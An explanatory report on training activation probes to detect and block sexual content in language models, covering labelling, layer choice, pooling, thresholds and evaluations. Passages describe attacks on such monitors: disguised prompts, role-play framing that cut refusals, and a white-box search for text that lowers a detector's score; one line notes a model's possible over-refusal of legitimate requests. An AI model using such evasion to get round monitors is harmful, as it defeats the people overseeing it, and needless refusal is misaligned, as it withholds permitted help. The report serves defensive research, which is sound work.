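# Detecting and blocking sexual text in language models with probes on their internal states

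## What does it mean to block sexual text from inside a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues a text. In a chat service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the user types a prompt and the model writes a completion, the text that follows. Companies that run such services forbid some kinds of sexual completion, and they can use a second program to check the model's text and withhold any that breaks the rule. Blocking from inside the model starts earlier, using the large arrays of numbers that the model computes as it writes. These numbers carry information about the text, and a probe, a small classifier, can detect sexual content from them. The system can then stop the completion or alter the numbers so that the model writes something else.

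No published study appears to have trained a probe for sexual text, tested it under sustained attack, and also tried to switch the concept off permanently. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly with general harmfulness, toxic language, cyberattacks, weapons, or nudity in image generators. Those results may not carry over to sexual text.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In an open model with eight billion parameters the list typically has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the vector already there:

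new vector = old vector + layer's output

Engineers call this running vector the residual stream and the vectors that the model computes at each layer its activations. A layer's output for one token also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector at the thousandth token can carry information about a character's age that the prompt gave at the tenth. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. A completion of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and each round gives a monitor new activations to read.

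Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in this space of vectors. Under this hypothesis, a passage's activations shift along one direction as it becomes more sexual. In a toy example with two numbers per token instead of thousands, let that direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one, and let the activations at some token be h = (5, 2.5). The dot product, 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5, measures how far h lies along v. A simple probe raises a flag if this score exceeds a threshold. Steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector during generation, uses the same direction to change the text. Subtracting 5v from h gives (2, −1.5), which scores zero on v. The part of h at right angles to v stays the same.

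The hypothesis is an approximation. A concept may need several directions, or a boundary that no single direction describes. Models also seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap, and changing the activations along one may also affect related concepts, such as romance or anatomy. A high score on v does not prove that the model uses v to generate text, because a probe can detect a concept at a point in the model where changing the activations would not affect the text.

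### Judging the prompt, judging the completion, changing the computation

A filter that checks only the finished text works with any model, needs no access to the model's internals, and evaluates exactly the words the user would see. But it runs only after the model has generated the whole text, and it may miss a meaning that unusual phrasing hides but the model's activations still contain.

A system can judge the prompt before the model writes anything. OpenAI added such a check to ChatGPT in November 2026, when its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures to interrupt harmful behaviour. If ChatGPT identifies a request for child sexual abuse material, it stops the conversation and displays a warning, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. The request alone breaks the rule, so the system need not wait for a completion.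 A probe can make the same judgement from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

For most sexual content, it is much harder to tell from the prompt what the model will write. OpenAI found this out in 2021 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that a business customer ran on its models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026, quotes people familiar with the matter who said that the game sometimes steered players into violent sexual themes they had not asked for. It also escalated mild sexual prompts into much more intense exchanges. On another OpenAI interface, a prompt that only placed a man and his daughter in a room led to an incest scenario often enough to trouble staff. A check on the prompt alone would have missed this, because the forbidden content first appeared in the completion.

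The same problem shaped how OpenAI trains its models. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how, with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved from training models to refuse certain prompts to training them to make their responses safe. The paper's example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a hobbyist or someone building a bomb.

A filter can start judging the completion at its first token. OpenAI describes checking both the inputs and the generated outputs of its GPT-Live voice models during the conversation, after which the system can redirect or interrupt the response. A probe suits such continuous checks because the model has already computed the activations, and the simplest probe adds only one dot product per token. But an early verdict rests on less evidence. The opening of a love scene may fit a permitted story and a forbidden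 one equally well, whereas a filter that runs at the end can use the whole text to distinguish them.

A developer can also block sexual text by changing the model's computation, which need not involve deciding whether a text is sexual. The developer can steer the activations, or erase the concept by altering activations or weights so that it can no longer be read or used. Steering and erasure target the model's ability to produce sexual text, whereas a filter leaves that ability intact and discards some of the output. This difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Errors are also harder to find after steering or erasure. When a filter wrongly blocks an acceptable answer, the operator can look it up in a log, but a model with a damaged concept may give a vague or wrong answer about contraception with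 no record that it failed.

### Why one detector for sex does not implement a policy

"Sexual content" covers at least four categories that a policy may treat differently: consensual erotica between adults, sexual health and education, scenes without consent, and anything sexual that involves minors. Sexual health and education material shares much of its vocabulary with erotica but has a different purpose. For content involving minors, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) commits the company to disrupting any attempt to use its models in support of child sexual exploitation.

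Suppose a policy permits adult erotica, including graphic scenes between consenting adults, but forbids even a restrained, suggestive passage about a child. A probe that scores completions by how sexual they are will score the graphic scene higher than the passage, so any threshold strict enough to block the passage also blocks the scene. A more accurate probe for the same concept would not help, because the policy does not depend only on how sexual the text is.

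Adding a second probe for the presence of minors only partly helps. A leaflet on puberty contains both children and sexual anatomy, and may be exactly what a teenager needs. The policy forbids a specific relation between the two, in which the text sexualises the child. Consent is hard to detect for the same reason, because it often depends on the plot, sometimes on a sentence many pages back, and rarely on a single word. Activations may hold such facts, since each token's vector draws on the text before it. Experiments need to test directly whether a probe can extract them reliably, because success at separating sexual from non-sexual text does not show that it can.

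An "explicit completion" is therefore best defined as a completion with sexual content that the policy in force forbids. The same paragraph may be explicit in this sense on a service for teenagers but not on one for adults.

Around 2021, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's moderation tools could not separate the mainstream erotica the company wanted to allow from non-consensual scenes and descriptions involving minors. Employees also feared that erotica would crowd out other uses of the platform. The company's first content policies, in late 2021, banned erotica altogether. Some staff have since objected that the ban rests on similar logic to older bans on culturally taboo subjects such as LGBT content. A similar problem can arise in a probe's training data. If the examples labeled "sexual" include ordinary writing about gay people, the probe may learn to flag that writing as well.

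### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* reported that this would start in December and that ChatGPT would use its under-18 settings whenever it could not be sure of a user's age. OpenAI then postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026, and in March it delayed this "adult mode" again. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reported that OpenAI later that month put it on hold indefinitely, citing a shift of focus to other products. In September there was still no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica remained in place.

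Besides product priorities, the people who spoke to the Journal cited internal concerns and technical challenges, including how to lift the restrictions on erotica while still blocking non-consensual scenes and child sexual abuse. The plan covered only text, not erotic images, voice or video. OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed it in January, largely because of concerns about emotional dependence and access by minors. A better content detector would not have addressed the concern about emotional dependence.

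Access by minors depends on a separate classifier that judges the user. OpenAI (2025) described a long-term project to predict whether a user is over or under 18. According to unnamed people cited in the Hindustan Times report, the system at one point in its development mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the system performed similarly to others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof.

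In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media published an assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, the version with extra protections that OpenAI had introduced that summer. Its testers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, mentioning homework and middle school and sometimes stating that they were 13. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies but did not switch the accounts to the teen settings. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that OpenAI disputed the wider assessment, saying that much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully activated. That objection does not obviously apply to the age test. Still, the predictor also uses account age and usage patterns, which scripted prompts may not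 imitate well, so this serious failure in one set-up is probably not a good guide to the error rate for real teenagers.

OpenAI's published safety tests divide sexual content into more than one category. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026 and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, has separate tests for sexual content involving minors, sexual content shown to users under 18, and erotic material in images that users submit. The main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety evaluations, and all three GPT-6 models improved on sexual content for under-18s. Luna's score fell on the test concerning minors, but not by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI built these tests from cases that earlier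 models handled badly, so the scores do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. They also measure the models' behavior, not the performance of any detector that reads activations. OpenAI published a card for a successor, GPT-6.2, in November.

### Measuring failure, and why this concept suits the purpose

Recall is the share of explicit completions that the detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted completions that the detector flags. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output despite the defence.

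Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Moving a probe's threshold usually improves one and worsens the other, so a real improvement has to better one without worsening the other. There is an example from image detection. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that in early tests with partners, OpenAI's new classifier flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, which means that false positives fell while recall held steady.

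The attack success rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in its tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, where the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if all n fail. Its fixed set of attack prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not sexual content. OpenAI also cautions that some of Luna's higher robustness scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

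Sexual text is a practical test case for researchers studying whether a concept can be detected and blocked. A tester can recognise an erotic scene without special training, whereas judging whether a weapons recipe would work takes an expert, and a correct recipe is dangerous in itself. Studies of adult fiction are also easy to run because examples are plentiful, a leaked completion does little harm, and human testers can make many attempts. Annotators will still disagree about where romance becomes erotica, so a study has to decide which text should be blocked before it counts errors.

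These advantages apply only to adult fiction. Many jurisdictions criminalise sexual material involving minors, in some cases even when it is fictional text, so researchers cannot freely produce or collect examples to train and attack a probe. They may have to infer how well the probe detects this material from its performance on other categories, even though missed completions matter most here.

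## How is a probe for sexual content trained?

To train a probe, a researcher collects completions, labels each one as explicit or permitted, runs them through the model, and fits a small classifier to the saved activations. The model's own weights stay frozen. Finally, the researcher picks a threshold using completions held out from the fitting. Fitting usually takes minutes. Most of the effort goes into collecting and labeling the examples, and most errors start there too.

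### Collecting and labelling completions

Labels have to follow a written policy, and policies differ. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI labelled text for an early moderation classifier. That classifier was a separate language model rather than a probe, but a probe needs the same kind of labels. OpenAI's scheme has four levels of sexual content. S3 is sexual content involving minors, S2 covers sexual acts that could be illegal in real life, and S1 is other erotica. S0 covers medical and educational text, which the policy permits.

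*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses a different definition. Its judge is meant to detect material explicitly related to "sexual activities, anatomy, or desires", excluding only general relationships and non-sexual intimacy. A leaflet on puberty would probably be a positive example under this definition and a negative one under OpenAI's. Even a perfectly fitted probe trained on one set of labels would therefore look inaccurate on the other. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) had this problem when its probes flagged a social media post that mentioned masturbation and a request for bikini wallpapers, both of which the test sets had labelled non-harmful.

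Annotators make mistakes even when the policy is clear. Markov's team held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and then audited the labels. For each category, they rechecked ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. Auditing random samples had revealed little, because almost all ordinary text is harmless and everyone agrees about it. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, used it to score the other half, and flagged samples where the model disagreed with the label. If more than 30% of the flagged samples they audited were mislabelled, they relabelled all the flagged samples.

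Explicit text is rare in most traffic. Only 1.49% of OpenAI's random samples contained sexual content, and 0.24% fell in the category concerning minors. The team raised these shares to 25.53% and 2.42% by active learning, in which they chose to annotate texts that the current classifier scored highly or was least sure about. This method seldom selects sexual text that the classifier confidently misses, so they also kept a stream of purely random samples.

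Ideally the completions come from the model that the probe will monitor. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) gave a model toxic comments as prompts, let it write up to 64 tokens and labelled each response with a separate toxicity classifier. This method takes little effort, but the classifier's errors carry over to the probe. It also yields little erotica if the model nearly always refuses to write it. In that case, a researcher can feed in text from another source, because a model computes the same activations for a given sequence of tokens whether it wrote them or not. However, that text may differ in style from what the model would write.

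When positive examples are very scarce, extra negatives help. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. With one to ten spam emails, training against 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equal number raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. Doubling the positives with AI-written examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Using AI-written examples to multiply the positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the generator's style. The same could easily happen with AI-written erotica, which tends to be repetitive.

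### Storing the activations

The researcher runs each completion through the model together with its prompt and saves the activations at chosen layers and tokens. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, saving the vector from every layer at every token of a 500-token completion means storing about 65 million numbers, or 130 megabytes at two bytes each. Ten thousand completions would fill more than a terabyte. The toxicity study reduced the storage needed by averaging over the generated tokens, which left one vector for each of the model's 34 layers.

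There is no reliable rule for choosing which layer to probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*) got the best results from a layer about 75% of the way through a version of GPT-4o. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*) settled on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Tsatsos (2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*) found that the best layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 12 to 23, depending on the training prompts.

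Because the best layer is so unstable, researchers have to choose it using only the training data. A researcher who tries every layer on the test set and reports the best one will overstate the probe's accuracy. Tsatsos divided his training prompts into seven groups, fitted a simple classifier at every layer on six of them and scored it on the seventh. He repeated this until each group had been used for scoring once, then chose the layer with the best average score.

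### Fitting the classifier

The simplest probe needs no optimisation. Let μ₊ be the average activation vector of the explicit completions and μ₋ that of the permitted ones. The mean-difference probe uses

w = μ₊ − μ₋

as its concept direction and scores a new vector h by the dot product w·h. In a toy model with two numbers per token, suppose that explicit completions average (2, 0.5) and permitted ones (0, 1.5). Then w = (2, −1). The midpoint between the two averages is (1, 1), which scores 1, so adding an offset b = −1 puts the boundary halfway between the classes.

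Using the difference between the class means, μ₊ − μ₋, as the probe's direction treats all variation in the activations alike. A common refinement multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, giving w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This reduces the weight of directions along which texts vary a lot within each class, perhaps because of their length or topic.

Logistic regression has the same linear form but finds w and b by optimisation. It converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

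p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training adjusts w and b to make the average loss small. The loss is −log p for an explicit example and −log(1 − p) for a permitted one. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1 again, a completion with h = (1.5, 0.5) has a score of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. The loss is about 0.2 if the completion is explicit and about 1.7 if it is permitted. In the second case, the optimiser shifts the weights to lower the completion's score.

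A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can perfectly fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, even a random one. Researchers therefore penalize large weights during training. Even then, high accuracy on the training examples is very weak evidence that the probe will work on new text.

A multilayer probe joins the vectors from several layers end to end and learns a separate block of weights for each:

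score = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b

Reading all of a model's layers can give a probe different kinds of evidence, because early layers often retain more about the particular words and later ones more about meaning and what comes next. The researcher also doesn't have to choose a single layer. On weapons content, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) worked best when it read all layers. This requires a larger classifier, with 131,072 weights for 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, which makes overfitting easier when examples are few. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a more compact design that first combines the tokens within each layer and then learns how much each layer should count.

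### From token scores to one verdict

A probe that runs during generation gives one score per token, but the system needs one decision per completion. If the system blocks a completion whenever any token's score exceeds the threshold, small error rates add up. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens and the errors are independent. A harmless text of 500 tokens then has about a 39% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Real errors cluster, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 0.1%.

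Pooling means combining the token scores or vectors into one. The table compares five pooling rules on two invented texts of 500 tokens each. The first has 20 consecutive explicit tokens in the middle, which score 4. The second is harmless, but one stray token scores 4. All other tokens in both texts score −2, and the threshold is 0.

| Pooling rule | 20 explicit tokens in a row | One stray token |
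|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −2 | −2 |
| Mean of all tokens | −1.76 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Mean weighted by e^score (softmax) | 3.66 | 0.68 |
| Highest average over 10 consecutive tokens | 4 | −1.4 |

The mean misses the short explicit passage because harmless text dilutes it, and the maximum flags the stray token. Only the ten-token average classifies both texts correctly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* smooths its token scores with a similar moving average. The example favors the ten-token average because the explicit tokens are next to each other. The last token may also do better in practice than it does here, because its activations can summarize all the text before it.

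An attention probe learns the weights. It has two trained vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σ e^(q·hⱼ) (v·hⱼ) / Σ e^(q·hⱼ)

where j runs over the tokens. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines how far it points towards the concept. In softmax pooling one score does both jobs, as *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) explains. The attention formula looks costly to update after every new token, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that it need not be. A monitor can keep the two sums and add one term to each.

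The best pooling rule has varied between experiments. When McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, and the last token consistently did poorly. Tillman and Mossing found that the last token worked much better than a mean over normalised activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored text for environmental, social and governance topics, and found that the last token worked best for environmental text and the maximum for the other two. The best choice seems to depend on how widely the evidence is spread through the text. For a policy on sexual text, that could mean using a short window for graphic passages and the whole text for questions of consent.

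*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses per-token scores to draw heat maps over the text. A moderator could use such a map to find the passage that triggered a block, whichever rule made the decision.

### Choosing the threshold

The researcher sets the threshold on completions held out from training. For a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, they sort the scores of the permitted completions and place the threshold just below the highest 0.1%. With 10,000 permitted completions, ten score above the threshold, but with 1,000 only one does, so its position depends on a single text that may be unusual. The researcher then reports the probe's performance on a third set of completions, which influenced neither the weights nor the threshold.

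A threshold of p = 0.5 is rarely right. Researchers often train on equal numbers of explicit and permitted examples, and p then reflects that balance. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on balanced data and gives a completion p = 0.82. If only 1.49% of completions in traffic were explicit, the share of sexual content in OpenAI's random samples, the probability that this completion is explicit would be about 6%.

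### Hard negatives and keyword shortcuts

A probe trained to separate erotic stories from recipes, emails and homework help can do so perfectly by detecting fiction, or a few words for parts of the body. If it relies on those words, it will wrongly flag a medical leaflet. The remedy is to include hard negatives, permitted texts that resemble the forbidden ones, each chosen because a particular shortcut would misclassify it. Medical and educational texts contain the anatomical vocabulary. Romance has the characters, the physical closeness and the build-up, and refusals mention the subject but contain nothing explicit. The training set also needs explicit passages that use euphemism and none of the obvious words, or the probe can still rely on vocabulary.

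A token's activations depend on the prompt as well as the completion. When a user asks for erotica and the model declines, the refusal's activations still carry information about the request. If the training set contains no such refusals, the probe may learn to detect sexual requests rather than sexual completions.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that a probe trained on an easy dataset can score well on held-out texts but fail on reworded ones. They trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary instructions, and accuracy on held-out texts from the same datasets exceeded 98%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In the worst case, accuracy fell from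 98.6% on the original data to 8% on the harmless rewrites, with the probe wrongly flagging the other 92%. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently relied on the phrasing typical of the malicious datasets.

The models could make the distinction, since they answered correctly at least 96% of the time when asked directly whether a text was harmful. The training data seem to be the more likely cause, because the benign examples were everyday instructions and nothing in them penalised the shortcut.

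Tsatsos trained probes on a harder set, XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as one about killing a person. On types of prompt held out from training, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the margin fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Hard negatives therefore probably help, but mainly with safe text that resembles them. For example, a probe trained with medical leaflets as its only hard negatives may still flag romance.

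The best source of realistic examples is the service's own traffic. Markov and colleagues first trained a classifier on public and synthetic text, then added 60,000 labelled samples from production. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.726 to 0.943 for sexual content and from 0.779 to 0.911 for sexual content involving minors. They trained a full classifier rather than a probe, but there is little reason to think probes would benefit less.

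Even that classifier gave higher sexual scores to texts containing the word "her", which the team attributed to bias in text from the internet. A classifier learns to associate a word with the class in which it appears more often. Templates that put the same word in both explicit and permitted sentences can weaken this association, but they did not remove the bias entirely. McKenzie and colleagues addressed a similar problem in their synthetic data by discarding examples that a word-counting classifier could label from a few giveaway words.

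A probe may also treat Spanish as a sign of sexual content if most of the Spanish examples in its training data are explicit. Each language therefore needs explicit and permitted examples in similar proportions, including its own euphemisms and medical terms. Only about 5% of the training samples for OpenAI's classifier were not in English, and the team had not rigorously tested it on non-English text.

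For text that sexualises minors, keeping only the activations would not avoid the legal limits, since somebody must have the text to compute them. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) works around a similar obstacle in identifying models specialised in producing child sexual abuse material. Its controlled tests instead use models trained on adult pornography and on ordinary content. Researchers who work on text can still test probes on permitted material, such as puberty leaflets, child-protection guidance and non-graphic accounts by survivors, so the false-positive rate in this category is much easier to measure than recall.

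### Checking for shortcuts

The most useful check is to train a second classifier on the text alone, with the same examples and split. Tsatsos used word counts weighted toward rare words, and also short sequences of characters, which worked best. If this classifier matches the probe, the test provides no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. Keyword lists are an even cruder baseline, and their results depend on how many matches a page needs to be flagged. *What's in the Box?* (2021) searched web pages for terms taken from adult websites and found at least one on 2.36% of the pages, but ten or more on only 0.73%.

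If a classifier that receives only the prompt can predict the completion's label, the probe may also be detecting the request. To prevent this, developers can collect both explicit and permitted completions for the same prompts, so that the prompt no longer predicts the label. This matters especially for cases like AI Dungeon, where the model introduced sexual themes that the user had not asked for.

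Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can achieve by memorising. The researcher assigns "explicit" and "permitted" at random, retrains the probe and tests it on held-out completions. With balanced classes, accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays well above that, near-copies of the same text with the same label have probably ended up in both the training and test sets. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a stricter version called a control task. They gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A powerful probe can score well on both, in which case its high accuracy on the real task proves little.

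The split between training and test data also matters. Two chapters of one erotic novel share characters and style, so the whole novel should go in one set or the other. Tsatsos kept each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart and tested the probe only on types left out of training.

Finally, developers can check which parts of a text drive its score. Markov and colleagues removed words from flagged texts while the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. On average this cut a text from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation and passages that the model seemed to have memorised. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) inspected 55 probes for separate kinds of harm, each trained by comparing only ten harmful prompts with ten everyday ones. The top-scoring words included "say",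 "top" and "the". The probes averaged 90% accuracy on the original test data but 65% on new datasets.

### Prompted probes and sparse autoencoders

Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, compared several ways to get more from the same activations. Their moderation data consisted of 2,610 single texts and multi-turn conversations that experts had labelled by hand. They tested for harassment and violence, which had relatively many positive examples, but not for sexual text. They also tested for false answers to factual questions and for the sentiment of film reviews, with roughly 10,000 examples each. They trained on 80% of each dataset. The harassment test set had 149 positive and 373 negative passages, and the violence test set had 222 positive and 300 negative.

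The plain probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the passage's last token. With a prompted probe, a question such as "Does this passage contain violence?" follows the passage, and the probe reads the activations at the point where the model would begin its answer. The question presumably leads the model to gather the relevant information from the whole passage at that position.

A sparse autoencoder takes a different approach. It is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a very long list of features, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

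z = TopK(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector ĥ as close as possible to h. The aim is for each feature to correspond to something recognisable, such as insults or descriptions of injury, whereas a single entry of h usually has no clear meaning. Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder had about 512,000 features, with 64 active at a time. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion of conversation. They then took each feature's highest value across the tokens of each passage, selected the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

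Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples. With more data, the autoencoder probes roughly matched them, and both mostly beat the plain probe on moderation. Asking the model for a yes-or-no answer was a strong baseline that required no training, but any of the three probes could beat it with enough examples. Combining prompts with autoencoders brought no substantial gain. Taking the maximum across tokens was crucial for autoencoder features but made probes on raw activations worse, perhaps because a high value has a stable meaning only for the features. For harassment, ten features were enough for competitive results when training data were plentiful.

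The autoencoder probes generalised worse than plain ones when the researchers trained on English passages and tested on other languages, which matters for a service with users around the world. Prompted probes held up relatively well.

Prompting loses some of the compute savings of a probe, because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached. Placing the question at the end reduces the extra compute, since the model can process the passage once and reuse the result for any number of questions. Developers applying a policy on sexual text could then ask separately about minors, consent and educational purpose. Repeating the procedure after every token would take a lot of compute, so it is better suited to checks at intervals or at the end.

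The study did not systematically compare these methods with a classifier trained specifically for moderation. Tillman and Mossing report anecdotally that a much smaller model trained on a larger moderation dataset matched or slightly exceeded their best results. Companies that already have large labelled collections of sexual text may get the same result. The main reasons to use a probe would then be that it needs little computation and can classify text early.

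### Why a readable concept may play no part in the text

Probes can partly succeed even on an untrained network. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) trained probes to identify properties of children's stories from a small model's activations, then trained them again after resetting the model's weights to random values. The probes kept about 40% of their relative accuracy. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can recover some information about the text.

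A trained model's activations may record that a scene is sexual while the model chooses the next word using other information, or using the same information stored along another direction. Shah and colleagues removed all 55 of their harm directions from a model's activations at five layers, and the share of safe answers to harmful requests rose only from 89% to 91%. The model may not have relied on those directions, or it may have had the same information elsewhere, since new probes trained after each original direction was removed were still accurate.

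A monitor can work well with a direction that the model never uses, as long as that direction keeps tracking explicit text. Steering or erasure along that direction would have little effect on what the model writes. Such a monitor may also be easier to evade, because an input that shifts the activations along an unused direction can lower the probe's score without changing the completion much.

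## How well do these probes work on ordinary traffic, and what happens when one fires?

No published study appears to report both how often a probe misses explicit completions and how often it flags permitted ones. The closest evidence comes from prompts that describe sexual images. Studies that include completions tend to group sexual text with violence, hate and other harms under a single label.

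### Prompts for sexual images

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues describe a detector called Sentinel, which uses a model's activations at the last token of a prompt, before the model writes anything. They trained it on 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images on the web and 1,000 sentences that an OpenAI model wrote about happy scenes at home. They fitted a small classifier to every layer, kept five to eight layers that separated the two classes well but reacted differently to disguised prompts, and trained a final classifier on those layers together.

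The table compares Sentinel's accuracy when run on Llama-3.1-8B with that of two separate classifiers. One is a public classifier for sexual and other "not safe for work" (NSFW) text, and the other is Meta's Llama Guard 3, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

| Test set | Content | Sentinel | NSFW text classifier | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | NSFW image prompts with the sensitive words replaced | 96.3% | 89.2% | 82.6% |
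| MMA | Image prompts altered to pass NSFW filters | 97.6% | 94.2% | 61.0% |
| I2P | Image prompts involving nudity, violence, hate or self-harm | 96.5% | 62.6% | 51.8% |
| Labelled | Tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text | 84.3% | 83.7% | 37.9% |

On SneakyPrompt, Sentinel caught 92.5% of the harmful prompts without flagging any harmless ones. This is the closest figure in these studies to a recall rate for sexual content, as I2P has no separate score for nudity. The harmless prompts were probably easy, since Llama Guard had no false positives on the three image sets either. Sentinel's accuracy and recall imply that SneakyPrompt had only about 200 harmless prompts alongside its 200 harmful ones, far too few to establish a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

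Sentinel's accuracy on Labelled is misleading, because a detector that flagged every text would have scored about the same. Sentinel's precision, the share of flagged texts that were harmful, was 84.9%, and its recall was 99.1%. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 84% of the texts were toxic and that Sentinel flagged roughly 95% of the neutral ones. When the threshold was raised so that only 1% of neutral texts were flagged, Sentinel caught 25% of the toxic ones on Llama-3.1-8B, and between 5% and 26% across the six models tested. Sentinel probably did poorly because its only harmless training examples described cosy homes.

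Sentinel shows why a probe can help even when the model already refuses many requests. When Liu and colleagues wrapped harmful prompts in role-play and similar framing, refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of probes on the middle layers fell by only 6%. Using several layers also made the detector harder to fool. The team ran an automated search, with full knowledge of the detector, for extra text that would lower the score. The search always succeeded against a version with one layer, after 13 steps on average, but at most 58% of the time against the full detector, which is still a high failure rate for a defence.

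### Completions and general harmfulness

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, tested a detector called SIREN on both prompts and completions. SIREN averages each layer's activations over the text and fits a linear probe to each layer. It then keeps only the entries with the largest weights and passes them to a small neural network. They compared SIREN with guard models, which are language models that developers have retrained to label text as safe or unsafe. For each guard, SIREN used the activations of the original model before that retraining, so both detectors were built from the same model.

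The measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

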